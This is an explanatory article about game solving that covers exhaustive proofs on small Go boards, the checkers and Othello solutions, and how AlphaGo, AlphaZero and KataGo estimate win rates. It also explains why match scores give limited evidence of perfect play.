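Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6×6 would need 10^14 expansions or more, based on the tenfold growth in work for every two or three extra points. This would take their machine about 50 days at the optimistic end of the range, or about two years if the work grows tenfold for every two points. They consider 6×6 beyond reach without a qualitative advance.

Earlier forecasts for solving 6×6 Go were too optimistic. In 2004, van der Werf expected faster hardware alone to let an ordinary PC solve it in less than 20 years. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands thought programs like MIGOS should solve it within five years. Müller listed solving it as a near-term challenge in 2023, and 2024 slides from the University of Alberta describe it as a current project.

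Extrapolating from the 5×6 board gives a crude estimate of the work needed to solve the full board. The two proofs for 5×6 together took about 1.6 × 10^12 expansions, and the 19×19 board has 331 more points. If the work grows tenfold for every three added points, solving 19×19 would take about 10^122 expansions. If it grows tenfold for every two, it would take about 10^178. A billion machines like the one that ran Sanko, working since the Big Bang, would have completed about 10^34 expansions.

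The exponents are unreliable because they extrapolate from boards of at most 30 points to a board twelve times as large, and the trend is not smooth even on small boards. White's proof on the 1×18 board took 7,748 billion expansions, about five times as many as both proofs for 5×6, because play on a single row consists mostly of captures and recaptures. Better ways of recognising finished positions would lower the totals, and a mathematical argument might avoid the search altogether, as in Hex. But the totals are so large that faster computers alone will not make the search feasible.

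The values are even harder to extrapolate than the work. Black wins all 24 points on 3×8 but only 5 points on 3×9. The values of single rows repeat the pattern 0, 1, 2, 2 from 1×9 to 1×15, but the value of 1×16 is 1 instead of 2. In a conference talk, the Chinese professional player Li Zhe (2023) conjectured that the values of rows with an odd number of points alternate between 0 and 2, starting with 0 at 1×5. Kharma and Schintke's new values for 1×13, 1×15 and 1×17 fit this conjecture, but nobody has proved it for longer rows.

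### Claims about the 7×7 board

Some people describe 7×7 Go as weakly solved, mostly because of an analysis that Li published in 2015. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, announced it to a mailing list for Go programmers in *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015). Li concluded that Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules, that each of the first three moves is the only correct one, and that five main lines branch off within the first seven moves.

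Erik van der Werf asked in the same thread whether Li had written a program to calculate the value. A group of Japanese amateurs, with some help from professionals, had already reached a 9-point result in 1989. Van der Werf pointed out that such human solutions "were never really proofs in a strict sense". Huang replied that "weakly solved" was a direct translation of the claim in the Chinese article, and that Li did not seem to have written a program. A summary of another Chinese article, posted in the forum thread *Largest solved go board?*, describes the solution as a "weak proof" that would be better called a "study", and recommends checking it with a tree search.

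In 2021 the developers of KataGo built large collections of analysed 7×7 openings. Their best estimates of the result are 9 points under area scoring and 8 under Japanese rules, and the Japanese result is one point less than Li's figure. Japanese rules count surrounded points and captured stones instead of stones on the board, so the two systems often differ by one point. The developers say that their collections do not solve 7×7 either, since they are very far from exhaustive and almost certainly contain some errors. In a 2023 talk, Li gave the new Japanese figure as "8 (Not 9)" and said that nobody knows whether the analysis has reached the best play on 7×7.

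Other researchers have produced proofs on the 7×7 board, but for a different game, killall-Go. White passes on the first move, so Black in effect starts with an extra stone, but Black must kill every white stone to win. A group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan has solved a number of openings of this game, using neural networks to guide the search.

Killall-Go is easier to solve than ordinary Go because any living white group settles the result, with no need to count points. But for the same reason, a solved opening does not give the value of the 7×7 board. Black may be able to kill everything after White gives up a move but not when White answers normally. If White can live, Black cannot win all 49 points in ordinary Go, but any smaller margin is still possible.

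### What a reader has to trust

In principle, someone could check a proof without trusting the program that found it if they had a certificate, a record of the winner's reply to every move the loser can make. No certificate exists for the solved Go boards. Kharma and Schintke did not produce one for Sanko because a certificate under superko would have to record how each part of the proof depends on earlier positions, and how to do this is an open problem.

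Readers also could not rerun the earlier work. Kharma and Schintke found no public code, program or proof data for MIGOS, only selected lines of play in the papers. The public version of Expected Work Search is a minimal example that solves boards up to 3×3, and the 5×5 solver is not public. Kharma and Schintke have published Sanko's source code, with the command and outcome of every run that produced their values.

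The remaining risks are errors in the mathematics, errors in the program and faults in the computer. Solvers identify positions by short numerical codes, and two different positions can share a code. Van der Werf and Winands estimate a 4 in 10,000 chance of at least one such mix-up when MIGOS searches 500 billion positions. For all of Sanko's runs together, Kharma and Schintke calculate a chance of at most 2 in 10^16 that a mix-up made any reported value wrong, which is far lower than the chance of an undetected processor error.

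Ordinary programming mistakes are harder to quantify. Kharma and Schintke compared Sanko with simpler, slower methods on tens of thousands of positions and found no disagreement. They also deliberately made the program accept a stored proof with the winner reversed in 28,623 cases, and only one of these changed the final answer of a test search. They proved Black's side of 5×5 and 4×7 again in independent runs.

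The two solvers' results can also be checked against each other. Kharma and Schintke list thirteen boards that MIGOS had already solved, and the values agree on all but 4×7, although the programs use different search methods and come from different research groups. The explanation for the 4×7 disagreement rests on a short chain of small proofs, which anyone can rerun with the published code in under twenty seconds.

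## Games that were beaten first and solved later

Programs overtook the best human players of checkers and Othello in the 1990s. Checkers was solved in 2007 and Othello in 2023, and both are draws with perfect play. Both games have world champions, whereas the Go boards that have been solved are too small for championship play.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Checkers, or draughts, is a game on an 8×8 board in which pieces move diagonally and capture by jumping. Captured pieces never return, and a player who can capture must do so.

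Some people thought checkers was solved long before it was. In 1963, a program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won one game in a match against a capable player. People exaggerated the result over the years until some claimed that the game had been solved, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007).

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started the Chinook program in 1989 to challenge the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their title match in 1992, but withdrew partway through the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. Chinook took the title, and IEEE Spectrum describes it as the first program to win a world championship against a human in any game. By 1996 it was much stronger than every human player.

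The unfinished rematch did not settle whether Tinsley or Chinook was the better player. Even a finished match could not have proved the result of checkers under perfect play, which grandmasters had long believed to be a draw. But during the 1994 match, Chinook could already look up the exact results of many positions with eight or fewer pieces, and it relied on estimates for other positions.

### The checkers proof

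Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to extend the set of positions whose results were known exactly. They then searched forwards from the starting position until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions.

The backward part works by number of pieces:

1. With one piece on the board, its owner has won. There are 120 such positions.
2. With two pieces there are 6,972 positions. A capture leads to a one-piece position, whose result the program already has. Every other move leads to another two-piece position, so the program works back from the positions it has settled until it can settle no more. In the remaining positions neither player can force a win, so they are draws.
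3. The program does the same for three pieces, using the two-piece results, and continues up to ten.

The resulting databases give the exact result of each of the 39,271,258,813,439 positions with ten or fewer pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The group took seven years to compute the original databases for up to eight pieces and then stopped because the full problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, faster computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. They finished the ten-piece databases in 2005.

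These databases contain results that Chinook could not have found by searching ahead. One ten-piece position is a win that takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves, while Chinook normally searched 17 to 23 moves ahead during the proof.

In the forward part, a program called the manager kept the growing proof and used proof-number search to choose which positions to examine next. The manager sent each position to a solver, which first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds. Chinook usually returned only an estimate, so the solver tried for another 100 seconds to prove a result with df-pn. If that failed too, the manager used Chinook's estimate to decide how soon to return to the position.

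The solvers ran on about 50 computers in the final year. The manager's tree contains about 10^7 positions, and the solvers searched about 10^7 more to settle each one, so the forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions. The computation finished in late April 2007, according to *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007).

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The databases and the forward search together covered at most one in three million of them. Neither method would have been practical alone. A database of the whole game would fill about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. For a search without databases, Schaeffer and colleagues assume eight choices at each turn without a capture, 47 such turns in a game, and perfect move ordering. This gives 8^(47/2) positions, which is about 10^21. (They print 10^24.)

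The top of the proof is small enough to describe. Players number the squares from 1 to 32 and write a move as its starting and finishing squares. Black moves first.

- Black can draw by opening 9-13. The proof covers all seven white replies. After one of them Black must capture and the result is a draw, and Black gets at least a draw after the other six.
- Black has six other first moves. For each of these, the proof contains a white reply that stops Black from winning.

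Because captures are compulsory, many of these replies leave Black with only one legal move. The group had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

The group checked its results throughout, and other researchers independently verified some of the computations. When the group compared the main lines with published human analysis, it found mistakes only in the human analysis, and none of them mattered. Schaeffer told the reporter Kenneth Chang that the result was a computational proof and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof", since nobody could check every calculation.

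The proof gives Chinook at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. Chinook would not necessarily have beaten Tinsley, because a strategy that weakly solves the game may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. A long match between a perfect player and a very careful one could consist entirely of draws.

### Logistello and Takeshi Murakami

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the player flips every trapped disc. A player with no such move passes. The player with more discs at the end wins.

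In 1997 Logistello became the first Othello program to beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami, according to Yamana's *Othello AI Egaroucid*. It won all six games, according to Toki's history of the game, *オセロ(1973)* (2026).

Joel Feinstein had already solved the 4×4 and 6×6 boards in 1993, and the second player wins on both. *A perfect play in 4×12 board of Othello* (Ikeda, Toshimori and colleagues, 2023) recounts these results and reports that the first player wins on 4×6, 4×8 and 4×10. So neither the small boards nor Logistello's six wins established the value of the full game, which expert players correctly expected to be a draw.

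### The Othello proof

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, weakly solved the 8×8 game 26 years after Logistello's match, using a modified version of Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs. The method was to predict the results of carefully chosen positions and then prove the predictions:

1. Takizawa listed every position that can arise with 50 empty squares, after ten discs have been placed. There are 2,958,551, not counting rotations and reflections separately or positions where the player to move must pass. Edax evaluated each one for ten seconds, and for longer if it looked close to a draw.
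2. An algorithm then chose 2,587 of these positions. If the predictions for all of them were correct, the whole game would be a draw. Where the predictions gave the player to move a win, the algorithm followed only one winning move. Everywhere else it had to include every legal move.
3. For each of the 2,587 positions, the program looked another 14 moves ahead, to positions with 36 empty squares. It estimated their results with Edax's evaluation function, adding a two-move search when neither side led by more than ten discs. From these estimates it worked out which positions a proof would need.
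4. Edax searched those positions to the end of the game, which gave exact results.
5. An exact result sometimes contradicted the estimate, and then the proof could need other positions. The program stored the exact results, made a new list and repeated the process until there was nothing left to settle.

Yamana (2024) suggests why Takizawa split the game into stages of 10, 14 and 36 moves in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article on the proof for a Japanese computing magazine. Existing programs can search the last 36 moves exactly, though slowly, and can predict results very accurately after the first ten moves. They cannot make such accurate predictions quickly for the 14 moves in between, so Takizawa's program treated rough predictions as correct until exact results contradicted them.

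All 2,587 predictions were correct. Proving them meant settling 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, and the searches visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or roughly a billion for each one settled. The work was done on a supercomputer; at the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years.

The resulting player looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest. Edax takes a long time on some of the closest positions, and Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution.

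In normal play, Edax skips some moves that a shallow search rates as poor. This is not valid in a proof. In the thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, begun by ernest (2023), a reader asked whether Takizawa had turned it off. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the program always stops skipping moves in its final stage, when it solves a position exactly. Delorme then read Takizawa's modified code and approved it. Takizawa's change affects only the shallower searches that Edax runs first to find good moves.

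Nobody appears to have published a second run of the whole computation. Yamana's *8x8 オセロの完全解析に向けた並列ゲーム木探索* describes a University of Tsukuba project to speed up Othello searches, which did not repeat the proof. Takizawa published the code and raw results, so anyone can recheck individual positions. Rechecking one of the 1.5 billion positions would take about half a minute on average on one core.

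### How a good evaluation shortens a proof

In a match, a program plays the move it rates highest, so a bad estimate can lose the game. In the two proofs, as in Sanko, estimates only determined what to examine first. The sooner a program tries a winning move, the fewer alternatives it has to search.

The checkers proof shows how much work poor guesses can add. The manager sent 15,123,711 positions to the solvers for the 19 openings, but the finished proof needed only 3,301,807 of them. With perfect foresight, the group could have skipped the other 78%.

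Human opinion also guided the proof. After Black opens 12-16, the group needed one white reply that stops Black from winning. The reply 23-19 seemed to need the least work, because it forces Black to capture and so leaves only one opening to solve. But human experts thought that it loses, and the group's preliminary analysis supported them. The group chose 24-19 instead and solved seven openings, one for each black answer. The proof does not use 23-19, so the group did not have to prove that it loses.

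The manager also used Chinook's scores to outline the proof before filling in the details. At first it treated any position with a score above some threshold as a win, and any position with a score below the negative of that threshold as a loss. After finding a proof on that basis, it raised the threshold and repaired the parts that no longer held. It repeated this until the threshold reached the score of an actual win, so no estimate remained in the finished proof.

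Takizawa concluded that a solver could not stop at positions where one side is clearly ahead. Much of the Othello computation went into such positions, and some took a very long time to settle. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation makes systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games, though a proof still has to cover many of them.

In the later paper on semi-strong solutions, Takizawa measured how many positions a well-guided search needs to examine in 6×6 Othello. The program started from Feinstein's line of perfect play and examined 1.34 billion positions to find a weak solution. An attempt to list every legal position ran out of storage after 4.47 trillion, with 11 squares still to fill.

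### Why 19×19 Go has not followed

| | Checkers | Othello | 19×19 Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program won a title or match against a champion | 1994 | 1997 | 2016 |
| Value | draw, proved in 2007 | draw, proved in 2023 | unknown |
| Positions | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^28 | 2 × 10^170 |
| Positions searched for the proof | about 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^18 | – |

The size of the game accounts for most of the difference. The usual estimate of how many positions a search must examine, if it always tries the best move first, is the square root of the size of the full game tree. This can be far too high, because the tree counts a position again each time a different order of moves reaches it. Othello has about 10^58 possible games, so the estimate is 10^29 positions, but Takizawa's proof needed only about 10^18.

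The square root of the number of different positions gives a rough, low estimate of the search needed to solve a game, though no theorem supports it. The checkers search was about 4,500 times this estimate, the Othello search about 15,000 times, and the proofs for 5×6 Go at least 100,000 times. For 19×19 Go, the square root alone is about 10^85, which is far out of reach. Better evaluation could bring a search closer to the square root, but without some other shortcut, even perfect evaluation would leave a search of about that size.

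Checkers and Othello also become simpler as they go on. In checkers, forced captures soon reduce the number of pieces, and fewer than one position in ten million has ten pieces or fewer. This is why the forward search could reach positions already in the databases. Chess programs use similar tables for positions with few pieces.

Othello gets simpler because the board fills up. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, discs change colour but never leave the board, so each move permanently fills an empty square. A game has at most 60 moves, with about ten choices at each, and no position can occur twice. A solver can therefore reuse stored results without the history checks that superko requires.

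A Go board also fills up, but captures empty points that the players can then fill again. A position with few stones usually belongs to the opening, so a database organised by piece count, like the one for checkers, would mostly cover openings instead of endgames. Go solvers instead have to recognise safe stones and territory, which on the full board may not decide the result until very late in the game.

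## How AlphaGo judges a position

A solver has to follow each line of play until it can prove who wins, which may take hundreds of moves on the full board. AlphaGo stops much earlier and estimates the winner. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain how two neural networks reduce the search. The policy network narrows it to likely moves, and the value network makes it shallower by predicting the winner of a position without playing it out.

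### The policy network

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the network's answers with examples and changes the weights a little after each batch to bring the answers closer to the examples. AlphaGo's policy network takes as input the board and some simple facts about it, such as how many liberties each chain has. It outputs a probability p(a|s) for every move a in the position s. The layer sizes in the lecture notes *AlphaGo* give it about 3.9 million weights.

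DeepMind trained this network in two stages. The first used 28 million positions from games between strong players on the internet. For each position, the training changed the weights σ in the direction

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p_σ(a|s) / ∂σ,

where a is the move the human chose. This makes that move more probable. After three weeks the network's first choice matched the human's move in 57% of test positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

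In the second stage, which took one day, the network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Each game gave a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and the weights, now called ρ, changed in the direction

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p_ρ(a|s) / ∂ρ.

Training makes every move by the winner more probable, including the bad ones, and every move by the loser less probable. Good moves become more probable overall only because they appear more often in won games. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (Shaheen, Badr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improved network beat the first one in 80% of their games.

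The search nevertheless takes its suggestions from the weaker network, trained only on human games, because AlphaGo won more games that way. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo suggests that humans choose from a wider range of promising moves, while the network trained by self-play concentrates on a single best one. *Learning to Play* still calls the choice surprising and says it needs more study. Because the weaker network learned from human games, a move that strong players rarely choose starts with a low probability in the search, even if it is good.

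### The value network

The value network takes a position s and returns a number v(s) between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The win percentage that Go programs display is the same number rescaled as 100 × (1 + v)/2, so v = 0.4 means 70%.

DeepMind first trained this network on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game instead of judging the position. The 2016 paper reports a mean squared error, the average of (z − v)², of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

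DeepMind then generated 30 million new games by self-play and took a single position from each:

1. The human-trained policy network plays both sides up to a randomly chosen move.
2. The program plays one legal move completely at random.
3. The stronger policy network, the one improved by self-play, plays both sides to the end.
4. The position after the random move goes into the training set, labelled with the result of the game.

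This brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The two figures are close, so the network was no longer memorising.

Some of that error would remain after any amount of training. The policy network draws its moves at random according to their probabilities, so Black may win one game from a position and lose the next. Let m be the average result from some position. Since z is always +1 or −1, the expected error there is

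(v − m)² + (1 − m²).

The second part does not depend on v, and the first part is zero when v = m. So the value network that minimizes DeepMind's training error returns the average result of games between two copies of the self-play policy network, rather than the result of perfect play, which is always +1 or −1 with a half-point komi.

The 2016 paper is explicit that it estimates the value for its strongest policy in place of the optimal value.

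### The search

AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree from the current position by running many simulations. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the policy network's probability P(s, a), the number N(s, a) of simulations that have included the move, and the average result Q(s, a) of those simulations. Each simulation has four steps.

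1. Selection. Starting at the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where

   u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

   The bonus u is large for moves that the policy network thinks likely and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search tries them. The constant c sets how much exploring to do, and AlphaGo uses c = 5.
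2. Expansion. When the program has reached a position at the edge of the tree often enough, it adds the moves from that position, with their probabilities from the policy network.
3. Evaluation. The value network judges the position s_L where the simulation leaves the tree. The program also plays one quick game from there to the end, called a rollout, which gives a result z_L of +1 or −1. It takes the mean of the two:

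AlphaGo scores the position at the end of each simulation, s_L, as V(s_L) = ½ v(s_L) + ½ z_L, where v(s_L) is the value network's estimate and z_L is the result of a fast playout from that position. In the backup step, every move on the path gets one more visit, and its Q becomes the mean of V over all the simulations that have passed through it.

When the time is up, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. A high average after three visits may be luck, but a move gets thousands of visits only if its average stays high.

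The rollouts use a third, much simpler policy, which matches human moves only 24% of the time but picks a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. The value network is more accurate than rollouts in the opening, but rollouts become accurate near the end, when few moves remain. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind later replaced the equal weights with a formula that depends on the move number. The best formula gave the value network more weight early in the game and less towards the end, with roughly equal weights around move 150.

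DeepMind chose such settings by playing each candidate against a fixed version of AlphaGo and estimating how often it won. For the version being prepared to play Lee Sedol, tuning raised the win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 66.5%. DeepMind could tell which settings won more games against AlphaGo, but nobody could measure how far their play was from perfect.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

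AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, replaces the separate networks with a single one that returns both outputs, written f_θ(s) = (p, v). It uses no human games and no rollouts. Its input contains only the stones of the last eight positions and whose turn it is. Training starts from random weights and repeats three steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move.
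2. For every position it records π, the share of simulations that went to each move, and z, the result of the game.
3. It adjusts the weights θ to reduce

   l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls v towards the result of the game, the second pulls p towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so learning from those moves improves the network, which in turn makes the search stronger. According to *Learning to Play*, merging the two networks made move predictions slightly worse and result predictions better. The merged version gained about 600 Elo points, a lead at which a player should win about 97% of games.

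AlphaGo Zero also rotates or reflects the board at random before each evaluation, so that the search averages over the network's different biases. Under the rules of Go, all eight rotations and reflections of a position have the same value, so an exact evaluation would return the same number for each and averaging would make no difference.

AlphaZero applies the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) redefines v as the expected result rather than the probability of winning, because chess games can end in draws. In Go, a half-point komi rules out draws, so the two measures are equivalent.

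KataGo follows the same approach. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that it became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo trains a single network on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, with varying komi and ko rules.

Much of the gain comes from training KataGo to also predict who will own each point at the end and how probable each final margin is. If the value network learns only who won, and Black lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result does not show which corner. A wrong ownership forecast shows where on the board the mistake was. When Wu trained a version without these two predictions, it took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

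KataGo's network also receives some proved facts. One of its inputs marks the stones and territory that are safe according to Benson's test, which the exhaustive solvers for small boards also use. But the network can combine this input with everything else it has learned, and its output is still an estimate.

Of KataGo's outputs, the predicted margin is closest to the game-theoretic value. But it is a forecast for games like the ones KataGo trained on, and it comes with a standard deviation, whereas the game-theoretic value is a single whole number.

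### The moves A and B again

In the small tree from the first part, A loses because one of White's ten replies refutes it, and B wins because Black always has one good continuation. Random playouts estimate Black's winning chances at 90% for A and 25% for B. A Monte Carlo tree search starts from these misleading figures and must correct them.

The search rule before AlphaGo had no policy network. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) gives the standard version, in which the program tries every move once and then always follows the move j with the highest

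w_j / n_j + c · √(ln n / n_j).

Here n_j is the number of times it has tried the move, w_j is how many of those trials the player to move has won, and n is the total for all the moves. With c = 1, the search after A runs as follows:

1. In the first ten visits White tries each reply once. Black wins nine times, so A's average is 90%.
2. The refuting reply now has a perfect record for White, and the next six visits all go there. A's average falls to 9 out of 16, or 56%.
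3. By now the bonus for the nine neglected replies has grown enough to outweigh their bad record. The search tries each of them again, and Black wins every time. After 25 visits the average is back up to 72%.
4. White returns to the refutation for longer and longer stretches, and the average drifts downwards.

The same rule applies after B, where Black chooses the continuation and soon prefers the winning one. The table assumes that B's visits divide evenly between White's two replies.

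| Visits to each move | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| one per ending (10 and 8) | 90% | 25% |
| 100 | 27% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 99.5% |

After 100 visits to each move, the averages rank the moves correctly. A's average shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because the bonus makes the search keep trying White's nine bad replies. After n visits to A, the search has tried each of them about ln n times, so Black's share of the wins is roughly 9 ln n / n. The first nine wins also stay in the average permanently, even once it is clear that White would not allow them.

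A real search would send most of its early simulations to A rather than split them equally between the two moves, because A looks better. The simulations sent to A would bring its average down.

This example is easy because the refutation gets a visit within the first ten. In AlphaGo and its successors the policy network decides how soon an untried move gets its first visit, and the wait can be long. KataGo's search gives an untried move a provisional value a little below the average of the position it comes from. Suppose all of White's other replies lose equally badly, and one reply that KataGo has not tried would refute Black's move. With the constants in Wu's paper:

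- If the policy network gives that reply a probability of 1%, the search first tries it after about 500 visits to the position.
- At 0.1%, it takes about 35,000 visits.
- At 0.01%, it takes about 3.3 million.

In Wu's test games KataGo had 1,600 visits for a whole move, shared among all the positions in its tree. Until the search tries the refutation, nothing in the averages hints that it exists, unless the value network has already marked the position down. Moves with such low probabilities do matter in real games. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts at 1 in 10,000 the chance of anyone playing the move that helped Lee Sedol win one game of their match. (AlphaGo's search has different constants, so KataGo's visit counts do not carry over to that game.)

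### What a node stores

A proof search records that A loses as soon as it finds White's refutation, and that B wins once it has an answer to both of White's replies. More searching cannot change what it has recorded. (Under superko a record holds only for the histories its proof covers, but within those it is final.)

A node in AlphaGo's tree holds the numbers N, Q and P instead. They change with every simulation, and the program never marks the position as decided. AlphaZero uses the rules to score any simulation that reaches the end of the game, so some results in its tree are exact, but it averages an exact loss with all the other results. In the A/B tree, every playout ends in an exact result, and the average for A after ten visits is still 90%.

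DeepMind had a good reason to average evaluations: a neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and such errors tend to cancel in an average over a large subtree. Silver, Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaZero with chess programs that use minimax search, which passes a single position's evaluation up to the top of the tree. Minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to pick out those errors.

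For example, suppose White has ten replies, each of which leaves Black with a true 50% chance of winning, and the network's errors are spread evenly between −10 and +10 percentage points. Minimax values Black's position at the lowest of the ten estimates, on the assumption that White will pick that reply. The lowest estimate averages about 42%, which is 8 points too low. The mean of the ten estimates has no such bias.

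Averaging suits noisy estimates, but it is slow to reflect a single decisive reply, as after A. A solver can use minimax because the results it passes up the tree are exact, so there are no errors for minimax to select.

### What a win percentage forecasts

A half-point komi rules out draws, so under perfect play each position is either a certain win or a certain loss. If AlphaGo displays a 63% chance of winning, that figure depends on who is playing and cannot be the chance of winning under perfect play.

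In the A/B tree, the correct forecast of Black's chance of winning after playing A depends on the opponent. If White finds the refutation with probability q, Black wins with probability 1 − q. A White player who moves at random finds it one time in ten, so Black's chance is 90%. Black's chance falls to 5% against a strong player who finds the refutation 95% of the time, and to zero against a perfect player.

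An engine's win percentage is a forecast of this kind for players like the engine. In the 2016 system, the value network predicts the results of games between two copies of the policy network, and the search refines that forecast by looking ahead. In AlphaGo Zero and its successors, the training games come from the search, so the forecast is for opponents that search as the program did in training. When an engine gives Black 90%, two amateurs playing on from that position may win about equally often, because neither can find the moves that the forecast depends on.

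The forecast can also be wrong for the engine's own games, especially in positions unlike those it trained on. It may change after more training, because the players whose games it predicts will have changed.

In AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the percentage also ignores the margin. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty, so the programs often give up points to make a win safer. *Learning to Play* points out a move in AlphaGo's second game against Fan Hui where it chose a safer way to win. A program with a 95% forecast may therefore be ahead by two points or by thirty. Estimating the game-theoretic value in points requires a score prediction like KataGo's.

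### Brute force, and working out the game

AlphaGo's search examines only some of the possibilities, although people sometimes attribute its strength to brute force, meaning that it goes through all of them. From a Go position with 250 legal moves at each turn, there are 3.9 billion possible sequences of four moves. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero's speed in chess, a program would need more than 13 hours to examine them all.

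Stockfish, one of the chess programs that people usually associate with brute force, searches about 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero. Silver and Hassabis write that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

The argument for calling AlphaGo brute force is technical. In the mailing-list thread *Alphago and solving Go*, begun by Cai (2017), Brian Sheppard pointed out that AlphaGo never rules out a move for good. Because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing, the program would eventually try every move in every position, given unlimited time. Erik van der Werf, the developer of MIGOS, added that it would also need unlimited memory. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, agreed that the description is technically correct but thought it uninteresting. Wu argued that if the program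 deleted the 70% of legal moves that the policy network likes least, its play would look the same, because those moves would get no simulations in any reasonable time.

The search is certain to find the right move only in the limit that Sheppard described. With enough simulations the tree would reach the end of every line, exact results would outweigh the network's estimates, and the averages would settle on the true value, as they do for A and B. But no computer could run that many simulations, for the same reasons that rule out an exhaustive proof. In a real game AlphaGo stops searching while almost every line in its tree still ends in an estimate.

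Training left AlphaGo with a set of weights, not a record of the right moves. The 2016 policy network has a few million weights, while Go has about 10^170 legal positions. Small size alone doesn't rule out perfect play, since some games have a short rule that always wins. But nobody has proved that play based on AlphaGo's weights guarantees the result of perfect play against every opponent.

The programs also resign based on estimates. In its test matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%. A player using a solution to the game would resign only in a position proven to be lost.

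Game results are also direct evidence that these programs do not play perfectly. When komi includes a half point, one colour wins with correct play, and a perfect player would never lose with that colour. When AlphaZero played 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, it lost 19 with White and 21 with Black, and won the rest. Both programs therefore lost games with each colour, including the one that wins with correct play.

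## What match results show

AlphaGo's matches against people were far more one-sided than AlphaZero's match with AlphaGo Zero, and they are much weaker evidence of how close the program came to perfect play.

### AlphaGo's record

DeepMind named the early versions of AlphaGo after the people they beat. AlphaGo Fan won 5–0 against Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee won 4–1 against Lee Sedol in March 2016, with two hours of thinking time a side. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master also beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0 (Google DeepMind, 2017).

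AlphaGo Zero never played a public match against a person. After 72 hours of training, it played AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the time limits and conditions of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, running on 4 of Google's specialised processors while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, which beat Master by 89 games to 11, again with two hours a side.

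The last column of the table gives the highest loss rate that each score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence.

| Program | Opponent | Score | Loss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 45% |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 66% |
| AlphaGo Master | professionals online | 60–0 | 4.9% |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | 3.0% |
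| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 18% |

### Sixty wins in a row

Suppose Master loses a fixed share p of its games against professionals of this kind, and that the games are independent. The chance of sixty straight wins is then (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% at p = 4.9% and falls as p rises, so the record would be unlikely if the loss rate were above about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut to estimate this upper limit on the loss rate, which is roughly 3/n after n wins and no losses.

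The short matches prove little on this test. A program that lost 63% of its games to Ke Jie would still have a one in twenty chance of winning all three games against him. The main evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than people is the sixty online games.

The 5% limit is an average over the opponents Master met, playing as they did that January, and does not apply to opponents who play differently. Suppose Master had a weakness that professionals ran into by accident once in 1,000 games. There would be a 94% chance that it never came up in sixty games, but a player who knew about it could use it in every game. Researchers have since trained opponents to look for such weaknesses in KataGo.

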